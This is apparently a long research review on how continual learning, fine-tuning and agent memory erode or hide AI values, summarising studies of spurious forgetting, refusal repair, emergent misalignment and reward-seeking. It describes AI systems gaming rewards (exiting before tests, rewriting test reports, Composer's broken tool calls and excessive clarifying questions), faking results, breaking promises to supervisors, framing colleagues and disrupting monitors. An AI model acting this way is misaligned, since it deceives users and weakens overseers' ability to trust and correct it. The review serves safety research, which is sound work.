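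Retraining a model to test it also teaches it something, so a good experiment has to separate what the model remembered from what it has just learned.

### Invented people and lost answers

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) opens with a Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in a test. After the researchers trained it on ten examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant, it refused none. Training it on ten refusals written by the original model then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%.

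One experiment tested what a model retains after further training, using 200,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. A new model learned the attributes of 100,000 of these people from plain statements, then learned to answer questions about them. Next it learned to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

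The researchers then retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies made after those 150 steps, and to 96% for copies made at the end of the new task. One invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the model must have kept the facts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost the link between the questions and its knowledge, and call this spurious forgetting.

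The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same space as the earlier question training had, and largely undid it. Later steps moved in nearly perpendicular directions, especially in the lowest layers, which process the input first. The researchers therefore tried freezing those layers:

| Method | Accuracy on original people | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 11.2% | 99.9% |
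| EWC | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Freezing the lowest seven layers, stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

EWC did poorly because its importance estimates barely matched where the damage occurred. Freezing helped much more, but accuracy was still far lower than with replay.

Freezing six layers of the Llama 2 chat model during the obedience training reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 99.8% to 1.2%, while freezing three reduced it only to 79.6%. But freezing layers also makes a model somewhat worse at learning. When another model had to learn a series of factual corrections, freezing six layers lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%. Freezing would therefore work better for an agent whose new work resembles its old work than for one that has to learn something unfamiliar.

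### How training can hide a fact

Palit and colleagues offer a mechanism. In their simplified model, the internal representation of each fact has a component that all facts share and a component of its own. If the new facts all push the model towards the same group of answers, the representation of every old fact moves by about

−α × average error on the new facts

where α measures how much any two facts overlap. The separate components barely overlap, so they change much more slowly.

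Suppose a model scores four possible answers to an old question: Lyon 5, Turin 3, Boston 2 and Denver 1. Lyon is correct. The model is then trained on new facts whose answers are all American cities. If this training adds 4 to the scores for Boston and Denver, the model answers Boston. But Lyon still scores higher than Turin, and subtracting the 4 from both American cities would make Lyon the top answer again.

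Training sometimes reverses the shift without any replay. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size, so a large shared component shrinks the components that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, further training reduces the shared component because it makes those facts harder to tell apart. In experiments with invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then declined slowly as changes to individual facts accumulated. Palit and colleagues regard only that last decline as truly catastrophic.

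They found the same collapse in OLMo 2, a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters. Its old knowledge came back when it learned random facts about invented people, but never recovered by itself when it learned the makers of real products. This is probably because the type of product helps predict the type of maker, so the shared shift remained useful. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

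An agent's work probably resembles the product facts more than the random ones, since real jobs have patterns worth learning. Its operator should not expect hidden values to return by themselves. No one has shown that the same kind of shift hides values, but if it does, a test midway through an update could give a very different result from one at the end.

### One refusal repairs many

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, repaired damaged models with a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant refuses. They trained on it ten times and then tested harmful requests of many kinds. The table shows attack success rates (ASR) for models damaged either by 100 harmful examples or by ordinary training on summarizing conversations:

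| Model | Original | After harmful examples | Repaired | After summarizing | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

The repair lowered summarizing scores by at most 0.3 points. Refusals on narrower subjects also had broad effects. For a Llama 2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, one refusal about malware reduced the rate to 16.4%, and one about illegal activity reduced it to 0.6%.

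Zhang and colleagues explain this by the gradients that refusals produce. In each model, each refusal's gradient was concentrated in a few directions, which were largely the same across refusals. In Llama 3.1, 20 directions accounted for 92% of the gradient's squared size. One example could therefore provide most of the correction that a large safety dataset would.

We would expect this broad recovery if the refusals were only hidden, but it could also occur if they had been erased. One refusal helps predict another, unlike one person's birthday, so a model could learn a general habit of refusing from a single example even if nothing of its old habit remained. Qi and colleagues found that pretrained models with no safety training could already complete a refusal when given its first words. The repaired models also complied less often than the originals in every row of the table, so the example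 did more than restore what they had lost. A new habit of refusing would do the most damage through over-refusal, which the utility tests in the study's main comparison did not measure.

### Safety training leaves a trace

A better test compares models that behave equally badly but have different histories. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained pretrained models on safe answers for varying lengths of time, then on unsafe answers until their safety rates returned to within about half a percentage point of where they had started. When the researchers retrained the models on safe answers, those with more of the original safety training recovered faster. The researchers found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews and with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad conduct makes a model misbehave broadly.

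Equal safety rates can hide this difference because they measure only the total probability of safe answers. Suppose one model gives curt refusals 5% of the time, explained refusals 5% and harmful answers 90%, while a second gives curt refusals 1% of the time, explained refusals 9% and harmful answers 90%. Both refuse 10% of the time, but in the simplest version of Huang and colleagues' equations, the first step of training on explained refusals produces an increase in the refusal rate that is about 27% larger in the second model than in the first.

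The safety training also left a trace in the models' probabilities. In one run with a small Gemma model, the average probability per token of the original safe answers (a geometric mean) was 25% before any safety training. After the longest safety training and its reversal, it was 35%, although the safety rate had returned to its starting level.

This is the most direct evidence here for savings in relearning a value, but some of what the model retained may be writing style. Another model, Qwen3, wrote the safe answers for both the original training and the retraining. A model that remembered Qwen3's phrasing would relearn those answers faster even if it retained nothing about safety. Retraining on safe answers by a different writer would separate the two effects.

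### Recovery from broader misconduct

Refusals are an easy case because they are easy to teach. Emergent misalignment affects a wider range of conduct, including honesty and the advice a model gives. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on a small number of correct answers suppressed emergent misalignment in a model that had learned to write vulnerable code. Correct answers on a different subject also worked, as expected if good conduct was only hidden. The paper limits this conclusion to emergent misalignment.

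Even for this type, the speed of recovery may be partly an artefact of answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied only one model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore good conduct, and the second round of risky advice did little harm. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, according to their abstract, and they report in the results section that the repaired model could be misaligned again.

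*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an attempt to restore honesty without retraining. Training on risky financial advice had lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers took a direction associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the damaged model's activations as it generated text. Honesty rose to between 75% and 79%, depending on the method, so the damaged model still responded to the old direction. But these scores are far above the original model's, which suggests that the intervention added honesty as well as uncovering it. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%, whereas the original model had given none.

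The missing experiment is to take an agent that has become less honest, retrain it on a few honest reports from one kind of job, and test its honesty in other kinds. Giving the same retraining to a model that starts with the same honesty score but was never trained to be honest would show how much of the agent's recovery came from earlier training it had retained.

### Bad conduct can be hidden too

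If training can hide a good value without erasing it, it can do the same to a bad disposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that in 2024, researchers trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. It also reports that later work could predict almost perfectly, from the models' activations, whether the behaviour would be triggered. The behaviour probably persisted because examples without the trigger do not activate it, so they produce almost no gradient that would remove it.

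This can happen without a deliberately planted trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After the largest dose, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the prompt told it to format its answers like the code it had trained on, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that instruction. Even this rate is low, and the extra training had clearly helped. The gap was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data from the start. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned under ordinary prompts, compared with 22.3% under the code format.

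Retraining can also bring bad conduct back quickly. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the longer the original bad training had lasted, the faster repaired models became misaligned again. An operator who repairs an agent after a bad update should therefore keep testing it in the setting where it learned the bad conduct, and should not treat it as equivalent to an agent that never had the update. Restoring a version saved before the update would avoid the problem, but would also discard everything the agent has learned since.

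### While the value is hidden

Until someone restores a hidden value, the agent does as much harm as if the value had been erased. Suppose an agent receives 100 harmful requests a day and its operator tests it once a week. If its compliance rate rises from 2% to 40% just after a test, it will help with 280 harmful requests before the next test instead of 14, even if its refusals still exist somewhere in the weights.

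A lost value is easier to repair if it is only hidden. Zhang and colleagues' repair took only a minute or two of computing time, so for refusals the main difficulty is noticing the problem. But a quick repair may not last if its training data is narrow. Huang and colleagues found that models trained on a single stock refusal lost their safety faster than models trained on refusals in ten different styles, even when the later training was harmless.

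Repeated repairs may also stop working. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) describes five rounds of harmful training, each followed by repair, on a Llama 3.1 model. With one widely used human-preference dataset, the first repair lowered the model's unsafety score from 0.74 to 0.63. In later rounds, neither the harmful training nor the repair changed the score much, and it settled at about 0.77. In the visual-task experiment, however, repeated practice made the old task harder to forget, perhaps because none of the other tasks trained the network to do the opposite.

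## When the new training rewards different conduct

Catastrophic forgetting is a side effect of new training. The chemistry training that weakened refusals in Minder and colleagues' models did not reward them for helping criminals, so replay could prevent most of the damage. But training on an agent's work can also reward it for doing what its values forbid. If a sales agent gets more reward when it misleads customers, training will make it less honest even if honesty and selling share no weights.

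Joint training on old and new data can teach a network both tasks only if the tasks are compatible. McCloskey and Cohen's network could have learned both sets of sums from mixed examples. But suppose an agent's stored examples show it reporting a failed test honestly, while the new training rewards it for hiding the failure in the same situation. No setting of the weights satisfies both objectives, so mixing the data can only produce a compromise.

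### A price on changing

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. If training maximizes the reward minus β times that divergence, the best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

old probability × exp(reward / β)

Take an agent that cannot make a test pass. It reports the failure 99% of the time and fakes a pass 1% of the time, and faking earns one more point of reward. The result depends on β:

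| Penalty strength β | Odds of faking multiplied by | Faking after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The penalty discourages departures from old behaviour, but the agent still fakes results when the reward for faking outweighs it. The penalty applies equally to good and bad changes. A legitimate debugging technique that the agent initially used 1% of the time, and that also earned one more point, would end at the same percentages as faking. An operator who sets β to 1 to stop the agent from faking results also prevents it from learning the technique.

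Replay can penalize dishonesty specifically, which is probably why it coped fairly well with poisoned fine-tuning data. But the network can still satisfy both objectives by learning to tell stored examples from real work. The agent would then fake results in real work but report failures honestly in situations like the replayed ones, so tests that resemble the replay buffer would make its honesty look intact. Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o models, trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code, similarly gave misaligned answers mainly when the prompt resembled that code.

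### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor already trains a coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of its users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that simulated coding environments reproduce a programmer's computer well but the programmer badly. Training on real use avoids having to simulate a person. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users and collects billions of tokens of their interactions with it.
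2. Its software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights according to those rewards.
4. The new version takes a set of evaluations, including the company's own CursorBench, which look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5 improved on each reported measure. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster.

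The speed serves to keep the data almost entirely on-policy, which should limit incidental forgetting. But it offers no protection if the reward favours the wrong conduct, as happened in two cases Jackson and colleagues describe.

Composer, Cursor's coding model, has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Composer began producing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A plausible explanation is that training made ordinary failures rarer without reducing broken calls, so broken calls became a larger share of the total. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

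The other exploit involved behaviour that is good in moderation. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it was not penalised for code it did not write. It began to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions instead of edits. The reward kept favouring this however many questions Composer asked, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward. A test of values might well have missed this, because asking before acting usually looks like caution.

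Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend) harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users with work to finish will complain, in effect reporting each exploit as a bug. This argument is convincing for the two exploits they found, which gave users less than they had asked for, but much less so for conduct that users like or can't see. An agent that presents a guess as a tested fix may get a good reaction within the hour and cause a failure a month later. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to provide clearer feedback because users will judge finished work, but users will still judge only what they can observe. They mention no test of honesty or refusals before each release.

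### Traits that rise along with the reward

A reward can change a value without anyone rewarding the change directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. For a trait that can be scored from the text of an answer, the equation is

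change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose half of a coding agent's reports sound confident and half cautious, and users react slightly better to the confident ones. One update makes confident reports 2% more likely and cautious reports 2% less likely. The share of confident reports rises from 50% to 51%, and the covariance is 0.51 − 0.50 = 0.01. If the same advantage persisted, 60 updates would raise the share to about 92%, although nobody had asked for confidence and the reports were no more accurate.

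Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a small artificial policy with 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but a trait positively correlated with quality rose during training, and a negatively correlated one fell. A trait that no answer showed could not change. They then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. The share of suggestions that were right varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. They measured sycophancy by how much a wrong suggestion shifted the model towards that answer, and the equation's estimates of the change in sycophancy closely matched the changes they measured directly.

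The Price equation follows from the definitions, so this experiment mainly shows that samples of ordinary size are enough to estimate its terms. That could still help an operator, who could compute the covariance for honesty or sycophancy after every update. But the operator has to think of the trait first and have a reliable way to score it.

Forecasting is harder than measuring. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning helped predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but that some behaviours became far more or less common along the way. Predictions improved when they also included how well each behaviour scored under the reward. In its formula, a behaviour's log-weight grows in each batch by

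κη × π × Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage over other attempts, and κη is a constant of the training setup.

Since growth depends on π, rare behaviours grow very slowly at first. If the advantage stays constant, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about as long as the rise from 0.2% to 10%. An evaluation with a few hundred prompts would probably turn up no instances of the behaviour during the first of those rises. Under this formula, an operator should worry about a rare kind of misconduct with a large advantage even when its rate looks stable.

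Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, has a similar aim. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The measurements are meant to help researchers compare and test their arguments about such changes on a common basis, since those arguments are now mostly qualitative. If the framework works for agents in use, an operator could find and change the part of the reward that was making an agent less honest. The Price equation alone does not identify that part.

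### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

Hitchhiking explains how traits spread within rewarded work, but misconduct can also spread to situations where nobody rewarded it, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning models on insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic later found it in models that had learned to cheat in the company's reinforcement learning environments for coding.

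Anthropic's models and environments are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained Olmo and GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on hard programming problems and left three ways to cheat. A program could exit before the tests ran, return an object that compared as equal to any expected answer, or rewrite the test report. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as formatting the reasoning correctly.

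The models learned about the cheats in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the instructions described the cheats and prohibited them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most settings. In the other version, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the cheats, such as news articles and blog posts. The prompts did not mention the cheats. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this version, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

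The researchers then tested the models on unrelated matters. A strict automated judge counted only clear misconduct, such as deliberate harm or power-seeking, because earlier judges had often mistaken confused answers for malice. These are the misalignment rates for the Olmo models that had learned from documents:

| Model | Questions from Betley and colleagues | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
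|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Misconduct spread very unevenly. Most of the increase came from a single scenario, and the rates on general questions stayed low. The larger Olmo model was significantly worse than a control model trained in the same way with the cheats disabled. The result for the smaller model is less certain, because its control also drifted slightly towards misalignment. When the researchers fine-tuned the larger model on insecure code, as in the original discovery, its overall misalignment score rose by only about four points. Operators can therefore expect reward hacking to lead to some other misconduct, but they can't predict where it will appear.

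KL penalties did little to stop the cheating. In the prompted runs, the researchers tried β values of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. At 0.02, the formula above would multiply the odds of an answer that earned one extra point by about 5 × 10²¹. The training algorithm rescales rewards, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why such small penalties would not protect a value against a direct incentive. The penalty may also have hidden the change in behaviour. In a few runs with the higher setting, the model's written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem before it wrote a program that cheated. Golechha and colleagues say they had too few runs to be sure the penalty caused this. If it did, a penalty meant to preserve old behaviour kept the reasoning sounding honest but did not stop the model from cheating.

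Researchers still disagree about why misconduct spreads. Anthropic has proposed a persona selection model, in which a language model can play many characters and the assistant is one of them. Training on bad conduct would then change which character the model plays, and the new character would behave badly elsewhere too. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models show less of this because their identity as a particular assistant is weaker. They also point out that three cheats are easy to memorize, and expect a wider variety to produce more general misconduct. Real work offers far more than three ways to cheat, so if they are right, their rates underestimate misconduct in an agent that learns on the job.

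The interference account could accommodate this if all of an assistant's conduct depends on one shared representation of its character, because training on insecure code and training on lies would then overlap much more than their subject matter suggests. But no one could have predicted the 65% by measuring how similar programming problems are to office intrigue.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

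A model can also behave well for a reason that will not last. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies whether reinforcement learning teaches models to do whatever they believe will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their output. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer.

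To test whether a model follows the grader, the researchers gave two copies of it opposite beliefs. One copy trained on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards a certain choice and the developer prefers the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy then chooses what the grader rewards in its own documents, the model is following the grader. Including the developer's preference matters because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing.

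They applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. Their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although the task required it. These are the rates at which it broke its promise:

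| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the early one if it believed that honesty was rewarded. A test in which it had picked up that belief would have shown its honesty improving. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports the same pattern in a second honesty test, where the model suffered negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

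Training models to hack rewards had a similar effect. Redwood Research's reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. A weaker reward hacker, built on Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find it. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, however, an Olmo model's remarks that it might be in a test roughly doubled after about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. So a model can become more aware of evaluation without clearly learning to serve the evaluator. The variety of training tasks may explain why o3 and Olmo differ, though nobody has yet shown this.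 *Physics of RL* describes a mathematical toy model in which more diverse tasks make reward-seeking more likely to prevail over other habits, because it works on all the tasks while other habits work on only a few.

If the o3 result applies to an agent that keeps learning, its honesty could change quickly without any forgetting. The agent might learn from its work that users reward finished tasks and never check how it finished them. It would still know how to be honest, and might be honest on every replayed example, because those resemble situations in which honesty is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model may seek a grader's approval to avoid modification. A model aware of its training may therefore act to preserve its values, a possibility that forgetting theory does not include.

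### Values revised by reflection or passed between copies

The 2026 essay sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* treats these problems as part of a larger one. Its third essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways an agent's values might change after release.

Loss of developer control over generalization has the most evidence behind it. Before release, developers can remove training environments that reward misconduct and add data that teaches good conduct. After release, the agent continues to train on its work, and nobody has chosen that data with values in mind. The essay compares the agent to people who bill by the hour and may become less honest about their time, or who sell for a living and may become more manipulative. Cursor's exploits show that a live reward can favour unintended conduct, and the experiments on emergent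 misalignment show that such conduct can spread to other behaviour. Researchers have not publicly documented a released agent whose broader values deteriorated in this way.

The argument about reflection is more speculative. It uses Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. People do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians. The essay expects agents to reflect on their goals for several reasons:

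- Their values conflict, for example when being helpful would cause harm, and they have to rank them.
- Developers may ask for it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude hopes that the model will examine its core values and come to endorse them.
- Capable agents will face situations in which human preferences are unclear, so following instructions will not be enough.
- A change in an agent's picture of the world can undermine a value that depended on the old picture. An agent that cares about conscious beings might conclude that consciousness does not exist.

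An agent that learns can keep such conclusions and act on them later, whereas a chatbot without memory loses them when the conversation ends. The essay acknowledges that several researchers disagree with its view of what would trigger systematization, and it reports no experiment in which an agent revised its values this way. A retention method would also resist good and bad revisions equally. For example, reflection might lead an agent to extend its concern to animals, or to accept mass killing as a way to end suffering.

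*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an experiment loosely related to the missing one. Zhong had a model with 2 billion parameters score its own answers to questions about itself and about moral dilemmas, then trained it on those scores. Sixty runs began from the same model, and all ended somewhat differently. Some versions claimed human feelings, one was loyal to the Party, and another learned to praise its own answers as deserving full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project. The model scored its answers only with numbers from 0 to 9, so it did not reason its way to new values, but the runs suggest that an agent that controls its own reward could end up with almost any values.

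In the essay's third route, values spread between copies of an agent. Companies are likely to let many copies learn from one another through shared weight updates or memories, because separate learning would waste effort. A value that one copy acquired could reach the others. The essay repeats Alex Mallen's argument that values concerned with long-term influence would spread best, since a copy that holds them has a motive to pass them on. The documented cases so far are indirect. Some chatbot personas have encouraged users to post prompts that recreate the persona in other conversations.

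Experiments on subliminal learning show that a trait can pass from one model to another through training on the first model's output. The trait may also change in the process. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teacher models had preferences for red, crimson, scarlet or vermilion, and in some cases the student eventually preferred a related shade to the teacher's own. If values transfer the way colour preferences do, which is a large assumption, an operator who searched the other copies for one copy's exact fault might miss an altered form of it.

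### Repeated character training and withheld updates

An obvious reply is to keep teaching the values. The essay suggests that a company running a loop like Cursor's could add a small amount of character training every day before releasing the new version. The company could also retrain an agent quickly whenever the agent misbehaved in a situation developers had not foreseen.

Some evidence suggests that small amounts of training on beneficial traits can help. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI researchers mixed a little training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better than a baseline trained with the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment and related behaviour. Training these traits only in conversations about health also improved conduct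 on other subjects. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects on other models, possibly because those models had less room to improve or needed better data.

Neither experiment tested character training against a reward for the opposite conduct. In a real conflict, character training would be just one more incentive, and a thousand rewarded deceptions a day might outweigh a hundred lessons in honesty. The timing of character training could also mislead evaluators. If it comes last before each release, tests at that point will show the agent at its best, and its conduct may be worse by the time the next round of character training begins.

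The other response is to refuse harmful updates. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes that the agent not learn from any output a monitor rejects. An operator could also screen a whole batch before training on it. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during preference tuning. They predicted the changes in preference tuning fairly well from the data alone (rank correlation 0.741) by comparing the model's activations on the examples with directions that represent values. Whether this method works for rewards from live users is unknown.

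Cursor's broken tool calls show a weakness in leaving examples out of training. Suppose an agent gets a negative reward for honestly reporting failure, and a monitor catches every faked result and withholds the update. Training then makes honest reports rarer without penalizing the fakes, so the fakes can become more common, as the broken calls did. Giving the fakes a negative reward would correct this, but it would make the monitor part of the grader, and the agent would still gain reward from any fake the monitor missed.

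Changing the reward avoids the conflict. If honest reports received the same reward as faked ones, training would not change the odds between them at any value of β. Cursor's engineers fixed both of Composer's exploits by changing how they rewarded it, but they could see the broken calls and missing edits in their own data. Rewarding honesty requires someone to recognize it, and the user whose reaction sets the reward often can't tell whether the agent ran the test.

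## Agents that learn from stored memories while their weights stay fixed

According to *DriftGuard* (2026), persistent memory, which lets an agent learn from notes on its past work, is now standard in commercial agents. The agent's weights don't change after release, so forgetting theory seems to predict that its values will stay perfectly stable.

### New parts beside frozen weights

Designs differ in detail, but most follow the same loop:

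1. The agent attempts a task.
2. A user, an automatic test or the model itself judges the outcome.
3. The agent condenses the attempt into a note, such as a strategy or a record of the case, and stores it.
4. When a new task arrives, software searches the store for notes on similar tasks and adds a few of them to the prompt.
5. The agent attempts the new task with those notes in view.

This resembles a family of continual learning methods called parameter isolation, which freeze the weights an old task uses and give each new task its own weights. In the two-weight example, the trainer would freeze a and b at 1, then learn an add-on that subtracts 1 from a and adds 2 to b. The network would solve the new task perfectly with the add-on active, and its loss on the old task would still be exactly 0 with the add-on switched off. Training never changes the old weights, so the network can't forget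 the old task, but it needs more weights for every new one.

The guarantee holds only if something switches the add-on off when the old task returns. If it stays on, the loss on the old task is 5.2, the same as after plain training. Laboratory experiments can use a task label as the switch, but a deployed agent has no such label. Its retrieval software picks notes by their similarity to the current task, so notes about ordinary work can enter the prompt when a value matters.

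### Coding strategies and customer ratings

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent went through three rounds of learning on 50 real software problems and summarized the strategies that had worked. Its success rate on such problems rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers then put its notes in the prompt and made 160 requests for malicious programs. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of the responses were neither clear refusals nor successful attacks.

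The prompt containing the notes also encouraged the agent to use them for its current task. Shao and colleagues do not report testing that instruction with an empty memory, so the instruction itself may explain some of the drop.

A second experiment used memories of customer ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each prompt included six past cases and the success rate of every available action. In one medical case, the recorded success rate was 1% for sending people to the emergency room, because patients with false alarms had complained, and 99% for reassuring them. When a user then reported a gunshot wound to the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest and deep breathing.

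None of the seven models acted unsafely without memories. With them, an automated judge counted these unsafe responses in one run:

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
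| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

These totals are weak evidence of how often real work would corrupt an agent, because the researchers made the memories extreme on purpose and the printed prompts define success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The experiment shows how models behave once their memory is badly skewed.

In another version, the memory built up by itself as a customer service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds. The researchers gave it ten test queries after every tenth round. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. This is the problem of a reward that favours the wrong conduct,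 but here the agent learned from it without any training. A single run with ten queries per test can't show that sudden collapses are typical.

Shao and colleagues also ran a small test of honesty. They gave agents 30 tasks that required tools but disabled the tools, so an agent could only admit failure or invent a result. Adding a memory of about 1,300 past plans raised the share of invented results from 63.3% to 73.3% for Qwen3-Coder and from 60% to 70% for GPT-4.1, an increase of three cases for each model. Both models already invented results in most cases without the memory, so adding it made an existing fault slightly worse.

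### Memories drawn only from harmless tasks

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that built memories only from harmless tasks, without misleading ratings. The software normally retrieved three notes at a time. Some agents learned from 269 ordinary chores in a simulated home and then received 269 hazardous instructions. Others learned from browsing tasks on realistic websites and were then given the 100 harmful tasks in BrowserART and 657 from Agent-SafetyBench.

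When agents used a fixed memory compiled in advance, the ASR rose for all seven models on all three test sets, by between 1.8 and 14 points. Other agents added to their memory as they worked, and the researchers measured their ASR every 20 steps in the household setting and every 10 steps on the web. It generally rose early and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level.

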